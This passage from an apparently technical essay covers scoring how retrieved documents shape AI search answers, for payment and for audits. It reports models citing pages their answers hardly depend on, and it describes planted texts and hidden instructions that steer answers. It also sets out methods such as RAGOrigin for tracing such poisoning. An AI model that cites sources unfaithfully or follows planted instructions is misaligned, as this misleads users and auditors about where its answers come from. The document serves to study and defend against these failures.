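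Bajemon and Rochet, who work for a company, designed a content score that rates pages without running a search engine. Exaggerating the features it rewards raised a page's score by at most 6 points out of 100. However, the score hardly predicts which pages engines cite. Its rank correlation within a question was about 0.11, compared with about 0.4 for models that also used the question. That suggests a page gains more from answering the question than from a generally favored style. Bajemon and Rochet also cite earlier work in which many such tactics either failed or cancelled out once competitors adopted them.

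These results are reassuring about simple edits, but not about targeted attacks. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that people can easily manipulate the citations in AI search, and hidden instructions can change an answer completely. The experiment also measured citations rather than attribution scores, and a page's score can rise without more citations.

Some writing can exploit the scoring method. If v is the log-probability of the original answer, a page gets credit when the model repeats its wording, as in the earlier example about touching elbows, so a publisher could benefit from coining a distinctive phrase for a familiar fact. With MaxShapley, a judge rates how well a page supports each key point. A publisher might raise its rating by stating the point in one plain sentence, which also helps readers, or by adding text aimed only at the judge.

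### The platform's choices

The platform chooses the value function, the documents, their order and the judge. It can lower what it owes without falsifying a single score.

The platform has the most room to shift the scores through retrieval. Suppose it adds a free page, such as a public notice, that states both the renewal date and the price. Three pages now share the 6 points for the date and two share the 4 for the price, so the Shapley values are 2 each for A, B and C and 4 for the free page. If the platform keeps the free page's share, it pays publishers 6 instead of 10 for the same answer. Under the Banzhaf value it pays 5, and under leave-one-out it pays nothing, because no single page is necessary any more. The Owen value doesn't help here, since the free page has a different owner. Bad faith would also be hard to prove, because a good search engine should retrieve a reliable public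 page anyway.

The choice of v can move as much money, as the earlier comparison of probabilities and logarithms showed. The platform could also calculate scores with a different prompt from the one it uses to answer readers. If the scoring prompt omits an instruction to use only the documents, pages that repeat information the model can produce without them will earn less.

Document order affects the judge model's scores as well as the answer. On 30 MuSiQue questions with two relevant documents each, Patel and colleagues found that MaxShapley's agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher on the Jaccard index when the relevant documents came first than when the order was random. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave notably better scores than the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano, so a platform that saves money on the judge also changes the payments.

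Google's pilot uses a cutoff. Davies and Guaglione report that Google pays only when it judges that content "significantly" contributed to an answer. If that meant a share of at least 15%, Google would pay nothing for an answer that drew equally on eight pages. Patel and colleagues used a cutoff in their experiments for every method except their own, setting scores below 0.05 to zero and rescaling the rest, because tiny scores made the rankings unstable. This is reasonable when comparing rankings, but in a payment rule it would move money from small contributors to large ones.

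Even the choice between two respectable methods can shift the scores. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate how much musicians' catalogs contributed to AI-generated music. Two methods could rank the musicians similarly while their scores differed by orders of magnitude. A platform could therefore choose a method for the size of its scores and defend the choice by pointing to its rankings.

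### Post-training that lowers payments

A developer can shift the scores by changing the model itself. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, November 2026) showed that ordinary post-training can cut payments to authors. The experiment concerns training data, not retrieved documents, and its scores come from TRAK and LoGra, which use gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced an output.

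The conditions are deliberately difficult for the developer. An independent party holds authentic copies of the books, examines the model that actually produced the text, and chooses the attribution method. The developer can't see or test the method, and can only continue training its model.

The attack exploits the size of each example's gradient, which shows how the model's parameters should change to predict that example better. If the model already predicts an example well, little needs to change, so the gradient is small and the example tends to get less credit. Extra training on the authors' books should therefore reduce their payments. The developer can shift credit further by "unlearning" free books, which means training the model to predict them worse. This makes their gradients larger.

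Keating and colleagues trained a model with 11 million parameters on 20 books. In each of five versions of the experiment, they treated five books as free and the other 15 as belonging to authors who must be paid. They generated text from 200 prompts and examined five points in each passage. At each point, they divided payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. The table shows how much of each dollar went to the authors.

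| Model | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' text | Judge matches output to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Extra training on authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, with weak unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

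The strongest version cut the authors' payments by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. Under TRAK, the worst-affected author lost 88.6%. In a separate demonstration, the *Star Wars* script's share fell from 45 cents to 10 and the difference went to *Romeo and Juliet*, even though the model still produced text about Luke and the Death Star.

Keating and colleagues argue that the developer extracts more from the authors while paying them less. The evidence that it extracts more is mixed. GPT-4o, used as a judge, recognized the source book more often after every attack, but the model's accuracy at predicting held-out text from the authors' books fell from 68.1% to 48.4%. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model fit the training text too closely. The largest cut in payments came with the largest loss of accuracy, and a commercial developer might not accept that trade-off.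 The model is also tiny, and larger ones may respond differently. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can shift the scores even when an honest auditor calculates them with the right data and the right model.

The same weakness could affect gradient scores for retrieved documents. In the contract example, the answer's probability is 0.95 with the contract and 0.01 without it. If further training raised the first figure to 0.99 and left the second unchanged, the model would depend slightly more on the contract, because removing it would lower the log-probability by 4.60 instead of 4.55. But the slope of the log-probability with respect to the answer's raw score would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, so a simple gradient score for the contract could fall by about four fifths.

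Removal scores resist this attack because they use only the model's outputs. A developer can still lower them by training on the pages, as the previous section described, but then the answers really do depend less on those pages.

### Which scores are easiest to shift

Publishers can exploit the Shapley value most easily, by copying common facts and splitting essential ones. Leave-one-out doesn't reward publishers for copying their own pages, but it makes sabotage by rivals very effective. If a rival copies C, C's score falls from 4 to 0 under leave-one-out, but only to 2 under the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Han and colleagues' theorem doesn't address sabotage, because it concerns only the total score of the publisher who makes the copies. ContextCite approximates Banzhaf values, so it should behave much as they do.

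Gradient and attention scores are the easiest for developers to shift because they depend on internal calculations that can change substantially while the answers stay nearly the same. AT2 adds another way to shift the scores, since someone has to train the coefficients that decide which attention heads count. Publishers may also find these scores easy to exploit. Adding up the sizes of gradients over a document's tokens tends to favor long pages, so padding a page could raise its score. Keating and colleagues also cite research on training data in which the attackers are the data's owners, who earn more for hard-to-predict examples.

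The platform's choice of documents can shift the scores in all three families. Averaging limits the damage from a free duplicate better than leave-one-out does. That is a good reason to prefer averaging for payment, despite its problem with copies.

### Remedies

Removing duplicates before retrieval is the most useful defence against copying, since it also keeps copies from displacing other pages. It works well for exact copies but less well for rewrites, which can look like independent reports of the same event. The Owen value can then deal with any remaining copies and split pages that belong to one owner. This requires reliable ownership records, and a payment scheme already has some of these because it must know whom to pay. But publishers can register several companies. Some have a reason to do this even if they have copied nothing, because grouping essential pages can lower their owner's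 total, an effect known as the Harsanyi paradox.

This makes a rule that resists copying without ownership records attractive. Han and colleagues construct one, the Robust Shapley value, by reducing the weight on small sets of documents. In the contract example, A's owner gets 2 with or without a copy. The drawback is that the scores for A, B and C add up to only 7.33 before any copying and 6.33 afterwards. If the platform keeps the remainder, it profits from the copies and has no reason to remove them. Rescaling the scores would bring back the gain from copying. The remainder could instead go into a fund that pays publishers by some other measure.

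The total payment to publishers should not depend on how much credit free material gets, so that a platform or developer cannot profit by shifting credit to it. Suppose the platform must divide all 10 points among A, B and C even after it adds the free page. Each then gets 3.33. C still loses, because it is no longer the only page with the price, but the platform saves nothing. A fixed pool would also remove the developer's main reason for the attack that Keating and colleagues describe. But someone has to negotiate the size of the pool, and publishers would get all of it even for answers that came mostly from free pages.

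Another option is to make less of the payment depend on scores. Zhang and colleagues combine a fixed fee with a royalty, and calculate a benchmark for the royalty rate:

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

Informativeness measures how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured score rises by one unit. Risk aversion measures how strongly a creator prefers steady income. With an informativeness of 0.2 and a risk aversion of 1, the rate would be 20%. In tests on audio, the scores were so noisy that fixed fees were best for nearly all creators. For 6 of 22 creators, one method's informativeness was negative, meaning higher scores went with lower contributions.

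Royalties suit retrieved documents better than training data, because removing a document and rerunning the model takes far less compute than retraining the model without a catalog. But the formula treats errors as noise and doesn't account for people who shift scores on purpose. A fixed fee avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on scores, but it doesn't reward publishers for a page that turns out to be useful, and the largest publishers are in the best position to negotiate one.

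Even with these remedies, a platform could still change the rule after seeing what it would cost. The platform should therefore commit in advance to the value function, the treatment of order, the judge and any cutoff, and keep them fixed for the whole payment period. Publishing the judge's exact prompt would make it easier for publishers to tailor their writing to the judge, so the platform could keep the prompt private but give a copy to an outside party before the period starts. The rest of the rule needs less secrecy, because any publisher can work out the simple arithmetic that copying and splitting exploit, and hiding the formula mainly prevents publishers from checking their payments.

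## What the scores tell an auditor

An auditor can check a payment by repeating the platform's calculation under the agreed rule. In other audits, the auditor investigates how the model behaved, for example whether its citations are honest or which page led it to a false answer. The scores are only part of the evidence in these audits, and how much they prove depends on the question.

### Did the model use the documents it cites?

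A model can cite a page that its answer hardly depends on, as with the page naming Berlin as Germany's capital. Wallat and colleagues tested how easily this happens with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model first answered each question from five retrieved documents. The researchers then added a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document without any supporting facts, and had the model answer again.

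Adding the phrase to a random document led the model to cite that document for the phrase 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The model apparently chooses citations by matching words within documents on the right topic.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it is weak evidence about ordinary citations. Some of these citations may have been faithful, because a relevant page with the answer added could have influenced the new answer. Deleting the altered page and recomputing the phrase's probability would have shown whether it did.

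Wallat and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no probabilities. If an auditor adds irrelevant documents to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

Van Dort and Heuss show that citing and answering can be adjusted almost separately, at least in the small Llama model whose internal activity they studied. They identified the parts of the network that most affected whether a citation followed the answer. Multiplying the output of these parts by 1.2 produced over 90% of the missing citations and barely changed whether the answers were right. Multiplying the output of a similar set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. A developer could therefore raise a model's citation rate without making its answers depend more on the documents. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers,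 so citing and answering may still share parts of the network.

The most direct way to audit an answer is to compare each sentence's citations with its dependence scores. A cited document with a score near zero may still be a good citation, because another document may repeat the fact or the model may be able to state it without any document. An uncited document with a high score is more worrying, because the reader can't tell that it shaped the answer.

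### Does the model favour sources for reasons other than content?

In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a document's stated author affects citations. They used 500 questions each from the Natural Questions and MS MARCO datasets. Only one document in each question's list contained the answer. Llama 3 rewrote each document without changing its information, so every document had a human-written and an AI-written version. The prompt labelled each document "Human" or "LLM", sometimes falsely.

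In the clearest version of the test, all the documents had the same real origin and only the labels differed. The table shows how much better the citations were when the document with the answer was labeled "Human" and the others "LLM" than when the labels were reversed. Precision is the share of citations that pointed to the right document, and recall is how often the model cited that document.

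| Model | Gain in precision, points | Gain in recall, points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 to 8.7 | 5.2 to 14.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 to 14.6 | 8.0 to 10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 3.3 to 7.4 | 3.4 to 9.4 |

All three models favoured documents labelled as human, with gains of 5.4 to 18.2 points when the lists mixed human and AI text. The label had no bearing on which document contained the answer, though a preference for human authors might be reasonable if their pages were more reliable.

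The labels had much less effect on the answers. With human-written documents from Natural Questions, GPT-4 was right 78.4% of the time when the label favoured the correct document and 79.4% when it didn't. Abolghasemi and colleagues measured citations and accuracy, so their results don't show whether the labels changed which documents the answers depended on. An auditor could find out by swapping the labels and recomputing the attribution scores. If the citations change but the scores don't, the bias affects only what the model cites.

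These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently. But the same design works for anything else in the prompt that identifies a source. To test whether a model favours its owner's pages, for example, an auditor could swap the publishers' names and leave the text unchanged.

### Which document caused a false answer?

Attribution by removal seems well suited to this question. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, ranked a planted instruction first more than 95% of the time in the test described earlier, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples.

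Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe one failure in which the planted text added a single wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player. ContextCite ranked the planted text among the top three sources but not first. They had scored the answer as a whole, and most of it came from the genuine article. Scoring only the wrong detail would probably have put the planted text first.

In another case, the model refused to summarize an article, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester's self-immolation instead of the planted text. The model also refused to discuss that subject when the planted text was absent, so ContextCite seems to have been right, although the test counted this as an error.

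Several planted documents are much harder to trace. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added five texts per question to databases of millions of documents. All five pushed the model toward the same false answer or refusal, and the system retrieved five documents per question. Across nine kinds of attack on Natural Questions, ContextCite separated planted from genuine texts with 64% to 76% accuracy. AttriBoT, the fast version of leave-one-out, was 53% to 69% accurate. Guessing would be about 50% accurate if the two groups were equally large.

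Their own method, RAGOrigin, works as follows:

1. Rank the database by similarity to the question. Run the model on the first five texts, then the next five, and so on, until at least half of these groups fail to produce the false answer. The texts tested so far are the candidates.
2. Measure how closely each candidate's embedding matches the question's, how probable a second language model finds the question after reading the candidate, and how probable it finds the false answer given the candidate and the question.
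3. Put the three measures on the same scale and average them. Then split the candidates into two clusters and flag the one with the higher scores.

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin was at least 97% accurate against all nine attacks. Deleting the flagged texts reduced the attacks' success rate to 1% or less on all five datasets tested. The method needed to look beyond the retrieved documents, because it missed up to 80% of the planted texts when it considered only the top five. The missed texts could have caused the same false answer again.

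Redundancy is a more likely explanation for the poor results of ContextCite and AttriBoT than their use of a single measure of each text's contribution, because both methods do poorly when several texts lead to the same answer. RAGOrigin's third measure tests each text alone, so other texts can't hide its effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the use of a single measure, which is doubtful because each of RAGOrigin's three measures was at least 89% accurate by itself in their own results.

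Testing each text alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss texts that work only together. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that needs two planted texts in the prompt at once, like documents D and E in the earlier example. RAGOrigin was still 96% to 100% accurate, presumably because both texts closely matched the question.

A single score per document can miss the cause in either case. An auditor needs to know at least each document's effect with the others present and with them absent.

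Two of RAGOrigin's three measures concern how well a text matches the question, so a high score is reason to suspect a text but doesn't show that the answer depended on it. The clustering always produces two groups, so it would flag some text even if none had been planted. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably didn't come from an attack. This check correctly identified 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack.

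An attacker could also report a correct answer as false to get legitimate pages removed, so a person should read the flagged pages before anyone deletes them.

### Do the retriever and the model value the same documents?

A retriever ranks documents by how well they match the question, while attribution scores rank them by their effect on the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* applies attribution methods to both the retriever and the generator. A simpler audit computes the rank correlation between the retriever's scores and the documents' Shapley values for each question.

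A document's retrieval score and its share of the credit can differ a good deal, as they did for the Amazon reviews that Ye and Yoganarasimhan studied. Some disagreement is harmless, because most retrievers score each document separately, so two copies of a page both rank highly even though they split the credit for the answer. It is therefore fairer to compare the retriever's score with the document's value when it is alone in the prompt, v({i}) − v(∅). The audit should also leave out questions that the model can answer from memory, because the differences in value are then all small and mostly noise.

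The most useful cases to look for are documents that the retriever ranked near the bottom but the answer depends on. A slightly shorter list would have left them out, so the system may need a better retriever or a longer list. Documents that rank highly but add nothing, even when each is used alone, take up space and may distract the model.

Close agreement between the retrieval ranking and the attribution ranking doesn't show that the system is working well. To succeed, a planted text has to match the question and influence the model, so it may rank first in both.

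### Which reasoning steps did the answer depend on?

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Attribution can treat each sentence of this reasoning as a source, just like a sentence from a document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with AT2, which learns how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on reading questions that require reasoning and on questions about global issues. The sources were sentences or single tokens from the model's reasoning and from any document supplied. As in their tests on documents, AT2 predicted the effects of removing sources better than average attention and gradient size did, and about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each answer using many removals.

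This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that an auditor can score reasoning with little computation. Scores for reasoning steps are harder to interpret than scores for documents because each step builds on earlier ones. If the last sentence of the reasoning states the conclusion, the answer may depend on that sentence and hardly at all on the steps that led to it.

The same problem can hide a document's influence. Suppose a model copies a contract's renewal date into its reasoning and then answers. With the reasoning left in place, deleting the contract might lower the answer's probability only from 0.99 to 0.97. If the model writes new reasoning without the contract, the probability might fall to 0.02. To measure the contract's full effect, the auditor has to delete the contract and have the model reason again.

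Written reasoning may also have little effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks but only slightly for others. Deleting all the reasoning and asking for an immediate answer is a simple first check.

### What the scores cannot settle

A score shows that a document affected the answer, but not why. A page that states a fact correctly, a page that the model misread and a page containing a hidden instruction can all get the same score. The auditor has to read the page, and may have to edit it to find which sentence is responsible.

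One answer is also weak evidence about a model. If an auditor checks 20 randomly chosen answers and finds no unfaithful citations, the true share of answers with unfaithful citations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers with no unfaithful citations.

Many auditors also lack the necessary access. The table shows what each level of access makes possible.

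| Access | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Questions, answers and citations | Whether the cited pages support the answers |
| The full prompt, and new answers to edited prompts | Whether removing a document changes the answer, with some noise from sampling |
| Token probabilities as well | How much less likely the original answer becomes |
| The model's internal calculations as well | Gradient and attention scores, and which parts of the network affect citing |

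If someone without the full prompt rebuilds it from the cited pages, they will leave out any hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved but didn't cite. The scores would then apply to a different prompt.

An open model is a better substitute for some questions than for others. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that used GPT-4o mini, but RAGOrigin computed its probabilities with open models. RAGOrigin's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 97% or more with seven of these, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters. However, the attackers in these tests couldn't inspect the model, so they needed texts that would influence models in general. Two models may differ much more in how they use ordinary pages, especially if one can state the facts without them.

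### A procedure for an audit

The following steps assume that the auditor has the full prompt and token probabilities. An auditor with only the text can use the same steps if v measures how similar each new answer is to the original, but will need to repeat them more times.

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Write down the value function, the way of removing documents, the number of runs and what would count as a finding. Otherwise an auditor could try several scales and report the one with the most striking result.
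2. **Record the starting point.** Save the prompt, the order of the documents, the model version and the sampling settings. Report v(∅) and v(D) with the scores.
3. **Compute the scores.** With eight documents, evaluate all 256 subsets. These include every document alone, every single removal and every removal of a pair. Adding an irrelevant page to the list shows how large a score can arise from noise.
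4. **Shuffle the documents.** Repeat the calculation in several random orders to see how much the scores owe to position.
5. **Repeat the runs and report intervals.** If a document's score averages 2.4 over ten shuffled runs with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for its average is about 1.8 to 3.0. This describes one answer. A claim about the model needs an interval computed across many questions.
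6. **Remove documents together.** Compare the loss from removing each pair with the sum of the two separate losses. Then remove all the documents that make the same statement.
7. **Confirm the high scores.** Delete the document and have the model write several new answers. Do the same with a low-scoring document of similar length for comparison.

The examples used throughout show why the sixth step is necessary:

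| Documents removed | Separate losses | Loss when removed together | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, which both give the renewal date | 0 and 0 | 6 | Redundancy |
| A and C, which give the date and the price | 0 and 4 | 4 | No interaction |
| D and E, which are useless apart | 10 and 10 | 10 | Synergy |

If three or more documents repeat a fact, removing two of them still leaves at least one that supplies it, so the auditor should also test removing the whole group. The auditor has to find these groups by comparing what the documents say, because their individual scores may all be near zero.

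The seventh step checks the scores by having the model generate new answers, which show whether the statement disappears or only its wording changes when a document is removed. Suppose a false statement appears in 19 of 20 new answers with the full list of documents, 2 of 20 without document 4, and 19 of 20 without the comparison document. The auditor can then report that the statement depended on document 4, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.
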